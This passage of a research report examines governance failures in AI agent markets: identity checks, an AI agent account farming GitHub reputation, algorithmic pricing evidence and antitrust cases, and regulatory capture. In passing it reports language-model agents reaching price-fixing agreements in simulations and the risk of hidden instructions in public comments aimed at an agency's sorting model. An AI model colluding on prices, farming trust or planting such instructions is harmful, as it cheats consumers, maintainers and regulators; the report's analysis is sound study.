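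Proof of personhood limits each person to one credential. With this limit, the 20 reviewers on BSC who share one funder would have been much harder to create, because the funder would have needed 20 people. People could still lend or rent out their credentials, and those who need money most would probably charge the least. The limit also has to apply to each person's votes or ratings, not to the number of agents they run. People need not lose much privacy after enrolment if the issuer uses blind signatures, as Friedman and Resnick proposed.

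A cheated customer has someone to sue only if the agent is tied to a legal identity. Digital Bytes' *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores* points out that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, so responsibility for their actions falls on people or companies. But one person can own many companies, so in countries where registering a company is cheap, tying agents to legal entities may limit false identities less than proof of personhood would. Tying agents to companies works better if the market checks who ultimately owns each company, but this costs more and requires more disclosure.

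Ramji and colleagues add that a credential shows who a provider is but not whether its work is good. For one-cent requests, it may make sense to skip identity checks and accept an occasional loss. A market for $5,000 jobs can afford to require a legal identity and a stake, and its customers have more reason to insist on them.

### A record of real contributions

Identity checks offer less protection against an agent that uses a single name and builds its record through real work. In February 2026, an account called "Kai Gritun" emailed Nolan Lawson, a developer at the security company Socket who maintains the open-source database PouchDB. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the sender introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, offered to contribute code, and claimed that OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had already accepted at least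 six of its changes.

According to Digital Bytes, the account proposed 103 changes to 95 projects within days of its creation on the code-sharing site GitHub, then used the resulting reputation to promote paid services. Socket warned that similar accounts could help set up a supply-chain attack, in which someone plants malicious code in software that many other programs depend on. Socket did not report that this account had planted any malicious code.

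Digital Bytes compares the case to the attack on the compression tool XZ Utils, discovered in 2024, but exaggerates in claiming that the agent did in days what took that attacker a year. The XZ attacker had gained enough trust to plant a backdoor, whereas most of what Digital Bytes counts is proposals, which anyone can submit.

Still, the accepted changes were presumably useful, so removing false reviews wouldn't affect this record. But a maintainer might treat a long list of small fixes as a reason to let the account publish new versions of the software, and an agent can produce small fixes far faster than people can review them. Projects could require a known person to take responsibility before any account can publish, however many of its changes they have accepted.

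## Pricing software in real markets and in court

Payment records show who paid whom, but not whether the price was higher than it would have been under competition. The best field evidence on this question comes from petrol, apartment rental and online retail markets, where sellers have used pricing software for years. Some of this software learns from past sales, and some follows fixed rules such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival". Most of it isn't a language-model agent.

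### Petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time, so the researchers could follow prices at every station in the country. The same rule lets each station's software track rivals' prices almost perfectly, which in theory makes collusion easier.

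Stations don't announce that they have bought pricing software, so the researchers inferred adoption from how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in an article of the same name. For each station, the researchers found the week of the sharpest change in each of four measures: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, the response to crude oil prices and the response to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

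Stations that adopt the software may also differ from those that don't. An ambitious new manager might buy the software and also raise prices for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a head office's support for the software shouldn't depend on one station's manager. This method would mislead them only if head offices changed their pricing policies in other ways at the same time.

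Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect depended on the station's neighbours.

| Stations in the local market | Adopters | Effect on margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No increase |
| Two or three | Some of them | No increase |
| Two or three | All of them | Almost 40% higher |

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because a station with no rivals should also have gained if the software only helped stations predict demand. In a 2020 draft with slightly different measures, Assad and colleagues found that prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank, when both stations in a two-station market adopted the software.

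Margins in these markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which could mean the programs were slowly learning not to undercut each other. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles punishment, though a seller that cares only about current profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does. Tran and Yu forced price cuts in their experiments, but nobody did so in these markets, so the evidence of punishment is weaker than the evidence that margins rose.

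The data also don't show whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations bought software from one supplier, a2i Systems. The increase could therefore come partly from a shared supplier and partly from separate programs that learned to avoid price cuts. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software to find out.

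### Rented apartments

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which American apartment managers used which pricing program. They then compared rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. About a quarter of the buildings in their data used pricing software by the end of 2019.

One thing the software did was make rents respond faster to the market. In the 2008–2010 recession, buildings that used it had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings that didn't. In the 2014–2016 recovery, they had higher rents and more empty apartments. A cartel would have had no reason to cut rents faster than its competitors in a recession.

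But buildings with the software also charged higher rents and had more empty apartments in neighbourhoods where many other buildings used the same program. The share of nearby buildings using the other leading program had no clear effect. Since high local costs could produce the same pattern, Calder-Wang and Kim also tested for coordination directly.

1. Using data from ten cities, they estimated how readily renters switch between buildings when rents change.
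2. From this, they calculated the markup each building would charge if its owner maximised only its own profit, and the markup it would charge if all users of the same program maximised their joint profit.
3. They subtracted each markup from the actual rent to get two estimates of the building's costs.
4. They checked which estimate was more plausible. A building's costs shouldn't depend on how closely its neighbours resemble it, for example, although its markup might.

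The test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same program, but not between users of the two programs. It was inconclusive for the period after RealPage, which owned one program, bought the other in December 2017.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average markup in 2019, across about 4.2 million apartments. That is under 2% of the average rent of $1,431 in the ten cities. However, slides they presented six days after the date on the paper give $53. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, and estimated it at $70, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction. Calder-Wang and Kim also warn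 in the slides that their test is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

A PYMNTS article suggests why the $25 figure is so low. When nearly every apartment is full, a building can't take in many tenants who leave a more expensive rival. The buildings already barely compete, so landlords gain less from coordinating.

### Online merchants

Many online merchants use repricers, programs that change prices automatically in response to rivals. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that merchants who started using one cut their prices by 17% on average, and that market prices fell by nearly 10%. To avoid price wars, repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price in the hope that others will follow.

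Suppose two repricers undercut each other one cent at a time until a $20 kettle sells for $14. At night, one of them resets its price to $20. If the other follows the rule "one cent below the cheapest rival", it jumps to $19.99, and the cycle begins again. Neither program needs to learn or to punish the other. The merchant that resets gives its rival a chance to undercut it, much as Lee's price leaders earned less than their followers.

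In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. The two effects come from different comparisons, though they would almost exactly cancel out if they applied to the same market. Few merchants in the data used resetting, and the study's model predicts that prices could rise significantly if more did.

The Sling reports that companies sell Amazon merchants repricing software that they advertise as a way to "avoid price wars", although the software doesn't appear to share merchants' confidential data. But pricing software doesn't always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that algorithms are associated with lower prices in markets where consumers' search costs are higher, relative to other markets.

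### Firms across the economy

*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers American firms in every industry. It counts a firm as an adopter of AI pricing if the firm advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned "pricing". The share of pricing jobs that required AI skills rose more than tenfold from 2010 to 2024. Adopters' sales, employment and markups grew faster than other firms'.

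The link between AI pricing and markups is small. In *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (2026), the Kansas City Fed reports that a one-percentage-point increase in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs is associated with 0.3% more cumulative growth in markups. For a firm charging 1.5 times its costs, an extra 0.3% would bring the price to 1.5045 times costs.

Adams and colleagues present this as a correlation, and larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing in the first place. Job advertisements are also a rough guide to how a firm sets its own prices. The consultancy Deloitte posted the most AI pricing jobs, and some of the people it hired presumably work on clients' prices. Higher markups don't imply collusion either. In the model Adams and colleagues use to explain their results, a firm without rivals raises its markup simply by learning more about its customers.

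There appears to be no comparable field study of prices set by language-model agents. The German data end in 2018 and the rental data in 2019, before the first such agents came into commercial use. Anthropic's office market involved real goods, but its agents traded their owners' belongings rather than setting prices for competing firms.

### Why high prices may be legal

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two fuel station managers who agree by phone to charge €1.90 break this kind of law, but they generally don't if one simply sees the other's price and matches it, even though drivers pay the same. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities focus on communication partly because it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price.

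An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal *per se*, so a court doesn't need to examine its effects on the market. Courts do consider those effects when they judge most agreements between a firm and its supplier, under the more lenient "rule of reason". Pricing software complicates this distinction because competitors may all have agreements with the same supplier but none with each other.

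Lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its contracts with each firm are the spokes, and an agreement among the firms is the rim. A claim of *per se* price-fixing requires that agreement among the firms.

### Rivals that share a supplier: RealPage

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. According to its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the department alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on applications, leases, renewals and occupancy, which RealPage's software used to recommend rents to their competitors. It also alleged that rules called "guardrails" could override the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings. The department claimed that these practices amounted to unlawful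 agreements to share data and align rents, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software.

RealPage maintains that its use of the data historically lowered rents (The Real Deal, *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ*, 2025). The company agreed to settle in November 2025, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement's main terms are as follows.

| Practice | Terms of the settlement |
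|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | The software may use the property's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not come from an active lease |
| Local detail in the models | Nothing narrower than a state in the existing models, or than the whole country in future ones |
| Accepting recommendations automatically | Each landlord must set its own conditions |
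| Limits on rent changes | The same limits must apply to increases and decreases |
| Supervision | A monitor serves for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months |

One exception covers new buildings with less than two years of data. If the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area.

The settlement will work best if shared data caused the higher rents. Calder-Wang and Kim's test can't establish whether it did, because they had no access to the algorithm. Better information can also change rents when every landlord is still competing. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate this effect from collusion, but the work is preliminary. In some experiments, hiding rivals' prices from language-model sellers usually lowered prices, which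 gives reason for optimism.

The Real Deal reports that 27 landlords and managers also settled a class action for $141 million, and that Greystar agreed to pay nine states another $7 million. LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million as well, and a judge approved the deal in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $1.5 billion a year to rents nationwide. The 27 firms presumably collected only part of that, but coordination may still have been profitable for them even after the settlement.

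Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, accepted stricter limits on its own software in July 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the software can't use other companies' confidential data, even for training, or combine data from Willow Bridge's different clients. The government may inspect the code. If Willow Bridge switches to an outside supplier, it must accept a monitor unless it obtains a certificate that the product meets the restrictions.

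#### A case that failed

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, guests of Las Vegas hotels similarly alleged that the hotels had used shared revenue-management software to keep room prices high. The trial court dismissed the case, mainly because the guests hadn't plausibly alleged an agreement among the hotels, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025. A court also dismissed *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, a claim against casino hotels, because the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged an agreement among those hotels.

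In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, by contrast, a court in Seattle ruled in December 2024 that renters could pursue a *per se* claim against another supplier of rental software. The ruling only allowed the case to continue. Together, the cases suggest that buying the same program as a competitor isn't enough for liability, but that a firm takes a much greater legal risk if it knowingly gives the program confidential data that will help set its competitors' prices.

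### Separate agents that settle on high prices

If each firm has its own agent and the agents never communicate, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm wouldn't break the law in most countries by independently adopting pricing software, even if prices then rose. Most of the language-model pricing experiments use this setup.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes how prices can rise without even tacit collusion. Suppose one shop updates its prices every hour and its rival only once a week. The slower shop knows the faster one will undercut any low price almost immediately, so it gains little by setting one. It charges more instead, and the faster shop undercuts it slightly but still charges more than the competitive price.

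In a lawsuit filed in 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used a secret algorithm called Project Nessie to raise prices where it predicted other shops would follow, earning the company more than $1 billion. Amazon says the FTC mischaracterises the tool, which it stopped using years ago. A judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2024 and later scheduled the trial for February 2027. The case could show how far the law reaches when competitors have no agreement, because the FTC is relying on its separate power to challenge "unfair methods of competition".

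### Agents that message one another

An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal even if software carries it out. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors through pricing algorithms. The case is harder when AI agents reach the agreement themselves, as some language models have done in simulated vending-machine businesses.

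Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, discussed this possibility in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*. He argued that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". A manager who sends an agent to arrange a cartel would therefore be as guilty as one who arranges it by phone. It is less clear whether a manager would be guilty if they only asked for higher profits and never read the agent's messages. A manager who reads the messages and lets the agent continue would have a much weaker defence.

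Glad also expects software to make cartels easier to detect, because automated bids, changes to settings and questions to a language model leave records. More people may know about the arrangement, including engineers and salespeople, and any of them could report it for a reward. In January 2026, the Justice Department paid its first such reward, $1 million, to someone who reported bid-rigging in online used-car auctions.

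Another article published by PYMNTS warns, by contrast, that collusion could be hard to detect. Agents bargaining over, say, the last seat on a flight could reach cartel-like outcomes in private exchanges that nobody records and people may not be able to read. Which prediction is right will depend partly on whether firms have to keep their agents' messages.

### The law in late 2026

Glad applied the same reasoning to a language model acting as a hub. If two rivals give a model confidential data, and each understands that its data will shape the advice the other receives, prosecutors may treat this as an agreement. He suggested that one rival's data could shape the other's advice through training, because most AI providers train on users' inputs by default. This is truer of consumer accounts than of business accounts, whose standard terms often exclude customers' data from training.

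Hogan Lovells notes in *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* that the Justice Department has never brought a criminal case over an algorithmic pricing tool of this kind. Glad said he wasn't announcing a theory for future charges.

He was more definite about compliance. He said firms should know which pricing tools they use, what data goes in and where the results go, and should involve antitrust staff when they introduce a tool. He rejected "the model did it" as an excuse. He added that a lawyer's approval is no defence to a criminal charge, because prosecutors need to prove only that the conduct was intentional, not that the defendant knew it was illegal.

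Some states and cities have gone further than federal law. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also helps lawsuits survive an early motion to dismiss. New York has barred residential landlords from using software that coordinates rents among owners. Seattle and San Francisco have banned such tools in housing, according to an interview published by the law firm Goodwin. In the same interview, Goodwin partner Arman Oruc says New York's law faces a legal challenge. These measures are all aimed mainly at shared software, so they would do little about separate agents that learn to keep prices high.

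The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm much like an employee, in that the firm controls it and is liable for what it does. Britain's competition authority fined a poster seller in 2016 for using repricing software to carry out an agreement with a rival. In 2017 the OECD asked whether authorities should reconsider what counts as an agreement. A British government panel wrote in 2019 that the law might have to change if evidence emerged of algorithms colluding on their own, as Clark and Ershov recount. These positions concern pricing algorithms in general and predate today's language-model agents.

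### Agreement, outcome or design

Oruc defends the requirement of an agreement. Many firms will buy a good program for ordinary business reasons, and he argues that an innocent purchase shouldn't get them into legal trouble. Managers also know from the rule what to avoid. But it would leave the German drivers without a remedy if two separate programs had learned to charge them more. McQuade (2025) argues that existing law doesn't adequately cover even the RealPage arrangement, where the firms shared a supplier, and calls for new legislation.

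Judging firms by outcomes would cover every cause of high prices. But high prices can have innocent causes, and a firm can't easily know the competitive price in its own market. Experts may also disagree about that price. Calder-Wang and Kim's two estimates of the rental markup differ by a factor of two, so the choice between them could double a fine.

The third option is to ask whether a firm designed and supervised its software responsibly. In an article for the law firm Linklaters, Prompers, Ford and Plötz expect regulators to look at oversight, system design and whether the firm could have foreseen the harm. Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, in some cases firms might have to prove their algorithms hadn't contributed to an infringement. It also suggested extending liability to outside software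 suppliers.

Clark and Ershov point out that a program's pricing rules, unlike a manager's, are written in code, so authorities could prohibit the ones that support collusion. This works for a repricer with a resetting rule, but less well for a language model, because no line of its code specifies how it will respond to a price cut. An authority would have to test the model's behaviour, as the proposals for certification recommend.

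A standard based on design seems to fit separate agents best, because it doesn't require an agreement and gives firms something they can control. A firm could keep its agent's instructions and messages, test how the agent responds to rivals' price cuts, and investigate when its margins rise without an obvious cause. But in the experiments, the same agent could be competitive against one rival and collusive against another, so even a firm that tests its agent carefully may not foresee what happens when a competitor changes its software.

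## Evidence on regulatory capture: interviews, case records and simulations

Companies have reason to influence the regulators who write and enforce the rules for their pricing agents. Regulatory capture has the thinnest evidence of the four failures. Researchers can count suspicious reviews or estimate a markup, but to establish capture they have to show that a decision harmed the public and that industry influence led to that decision.

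The word "capture" also covers two separate problems. AI companies may capture the lawmakers and agencies that regulate them, and AI agents may capture the institutions that govern agents, such as registries, panels of evaluators and public consultations. Most of the evidence concerns companies, and it is a poor guide to what agents would do.

### What counts as capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which capture is the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, almost any successful lobbying is capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use a narrower definition, which requires that a policy go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes failed lobbying and bad policies that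 officials arrived at on their own.

The narrower definition requires some agreement on what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Experts in 15 of 17 interviews named preventing harm, but only some named innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty. Experts could therefore disagree about whether a light rule that speeds up innovation is capture or good policy.

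### What experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held the 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
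|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and shaping the research that policymakers use | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers deferring to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
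| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

One way to set the agenda is to move a debate onto technical ground. The former staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, since the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. Other interviewees described companies arguing that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or publishing voluntary safety policies that then became the starting point for legislation.

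Most interviewees worried about weak AI rules or none at all. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, although Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit might suggest that large AI companies would seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Most didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence industry had. The United States had no rules for general-purpose AI in force yet, so there was little enforcement to capture.

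The counts show which channels experts considered important, not how well the channels worked. Interviewees saw the list first, so some may have recognised a channel they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Wei and colleagues didn't contact anyone then working for a general-purpose model developer, so the interviews leave out the people who could best describe what these companies were trying to achieve.

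Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. These cases show that companies had access to policymakers, but they don't establish that this access changed any law.

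#### Counting cases in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for 27 "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. They state that the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

The results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from their own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes breaking existing laws and exaggerating what a technology can do, neither of which requires influence over an official.

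Two people labelled each article separately, then agreed on a final version. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. A regulator or court would probably struggle to apply the same categories if trained researchers with a shared codebook disagree this often about what a news story describes.

### Lobbying and campaign money since then

Spending records are more objective and show rapid growth in lobbying. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Anthropic, which first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023, spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, each a record for the company.

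Those three figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight puts the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two use the lobbying law's, so the amounts aren't strictly comparable.

Part of the growth in lobbying spending comes from young companies catching up with older ones. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that more than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, about the same as a year earlier and almost twice as many as in 2023.

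Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that lobbying spending doesn't show that any decision changed. A company that lists a bill in its filing may have supported it, opposed it or asked for a minor change in wording.

The government's decisions in this period didn't all favour the companies either. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports that AI companies failed to persuade Congress to ban state regulation of AI, and that the government used export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information about safety incidents. A fully captured government would be unlikely to do any of this, but companies may have had more success with technical provisions that attracted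 no press coverage.

#### Two rival networks

Far more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on such money, counts in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the November 2026 midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates.

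The donors fund opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which generally opposes regulation, received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, which favours more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred a nonprofit linked to Public First Action's network from spending the company's donation on elections.

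The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. As a New York state assembly member, Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes the act as requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. New York enacted the law before Bores lost the primary, and it takes effect in January 2027. His defeat may still discourage other legislators from sponsoring such bills, though a primary result has many causes and one result can't establish that effect.

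Voters may not have known which interest was behind an advertisement. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One campaign praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

By the general election, the networks had become more cautious. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers told him that the public had turned against AI. This fits Olson's theory, since a small group loses some of its advantage once a much larger one starts paying attention. But donors would also choose safe seats if they wanted access to the winner rather than to change who wins.

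Two rival networks may not cancel each other out, because in Laffont and Tirole's model rival groups can each suppress different evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic might disagree about safety testing but both prefer a rule that lets companies choose the tests.

### Telling expert advice from capture

Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is inevitable and useful, because companies know things that regulators don't. But a meeting can look the same whether a company is informing a regulator or misleading one. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

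Suppose an agency plans to require a safety test for every pricing agent. A developer says the test would cost $10 million per agent, and the agency drops it. If independent engineers confirm the figure, the developer gave useful advice. If the developer's own records put the cost at $200,000 and the agency asked nobody else, the case for capture is much stronger. The final rule is the same in both cases, so an investigator would need other evidence:

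- drafts from before and after the meeting, to see what changed
- an independent check of the company's claims, using its internal documents if possible
- the agency's response when someone without a financial interest offered similar or conflicting evidence
- any job, money or other benefit that the officials expected from the company

Public comments are one of the few places where researchers can see some of this. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence, their comments should contain more of it than those of other commenters.

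Among comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone.

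Businesses may still have influence that this method misses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so companies may leave the formal arguments to them. Tran and colleagues also removed reports that commenters had attached as supplements, where a company might put its technical material. Nor would the method count a company's private test data as a citation, though such data could matter more to an agency than published papers.

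Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of these, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses, so businesses weren't especially prone to citing their own work. But 64% of the research articles of their own that businesses cited were preprints, which other scientists hadn't yet formally reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

An agency's use of a comment does not prove that the comment had any effect. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite arguments in order to reject them, which helps them defend the rule in court.

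### Auditors that companies choose and pay

One response to the risk of capture is to rely less on a single government regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from many groups besides AI companies, including lawyers, teachers and doctors whose work AI threatens. It adds that capture can happen without corruption.

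Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed regulatory markets, in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a market would regulate. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete for customers. In the basic version, the company picks and pays its regulator and can switch to another, while the government can withdraw a regulator's licence for poor work. The design therefore relies on the government noticing poor work, and a company that wanted lenient treatment would have a reason to influence the licensing office.

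Environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat show what can go wrong when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied these audits in a two-year field experiment published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, although the true level was typically higher. The researchers changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories.

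1. They assigned the auditors at random, so a factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, so an unwelcome report didn't cost an auditor its fee.
3. They sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements, so an auditor who invented a reading might be found out.

The auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. The third change may be the hardest to copy for AI, because a second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is safe.

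According to Infobae, the White House accord of September 2026 also commits OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta to external audits, along with internal controls and supervision by their boards, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Because the accord is a form of self-regulation, each company will presumably be able to choose, pay and replace its own auditor unless the detailed terms provide otherwise. Gujarat's factories could do the same under the old system. Assigning auditors independently and paying them from a common pool would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, and companies could do both without waiting for a law.

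### Public consultations and false names

AI agents could influence institutions without persuading any official, for example by making a minority look like a majority. This was possible before language models. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake.

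Both sides benefited from fake comments. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced over 8.5 million of them. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters but fabricated many people's consent. The Attorney General found no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under invented names.

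The fake comments may have made no difference to the FCC's repeal of the rules, since the agency had proposed the repeal itself. Tran and colleagues excluded mass campaigns from their study partly because earlier research found that such campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. An agency that weighs arguments instead of counting them has some protection from false names, because repeating a weak argument doesn't make it stronger.

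Language models weaken this protection in two ways. They can word every comment differently, which makes a mass campaign harder to detect by searching for identical or nearly identical text, the usual method and the one Tran and colleagues used. They can also make each comment substantive enough to need a proper reading. An official who spends three minutes on each of 100,000 comments needs 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Wei and colleagues call this information overload. Only one of their interviewees raised it in early 2024, when writing a plausible comment still usually took a person some time.

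An agency could use its own language model to sort the comments, but a comment might contain hidden instructions to that model, like the manipulative business descriptions in Microsoft's simulated market. The agency could also ask a random sample of commenters to confirm their identities, as in Conitzer and Yokoo's voting scheme. Strict identity checks for everyone would discourage comments from some people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as employees who criticise their own company.

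Even perfect identity checks wouldn't solve every problem. Suppose 5,000 shopkeepers each ask an assistant to comment on a proposed rule for pricing agents, and all the assistants use a model made by a company that the rule would restrict. Every shopkeeper is real and has agreed to comment, so they would all pass the checks. But if the model tends to describe the rule unfavourably, the agency will receive 5,000 comments that reflect the company's view.

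### Who controls the rules for agents

Much of the governance of agent markets takes place outside government. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share an agreed set of rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In the third setting, there is no single regulator to capture, but whoever maintains a widely used protocol or registry has some of a regulator's power.

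Companies with a commercial interest created several of the main protocols. Anthropic, which sells agents, released MCP, and Coinbase, which earns money from cryptocurrency, launched x402. This doesn't mean either company has abused its position. A company can move a protocol to a neutral foundation, and the Linux Foundation already publishes A2A. But to judge a protocol's independence, an outsider would also need to know who appoints the people who approve changes, whether larger donors get more votes, and whether users can remove a maintainer who favours one company. If one company employs most of the engineers working on a protocol, it may shape the protocol regardless of the charter.

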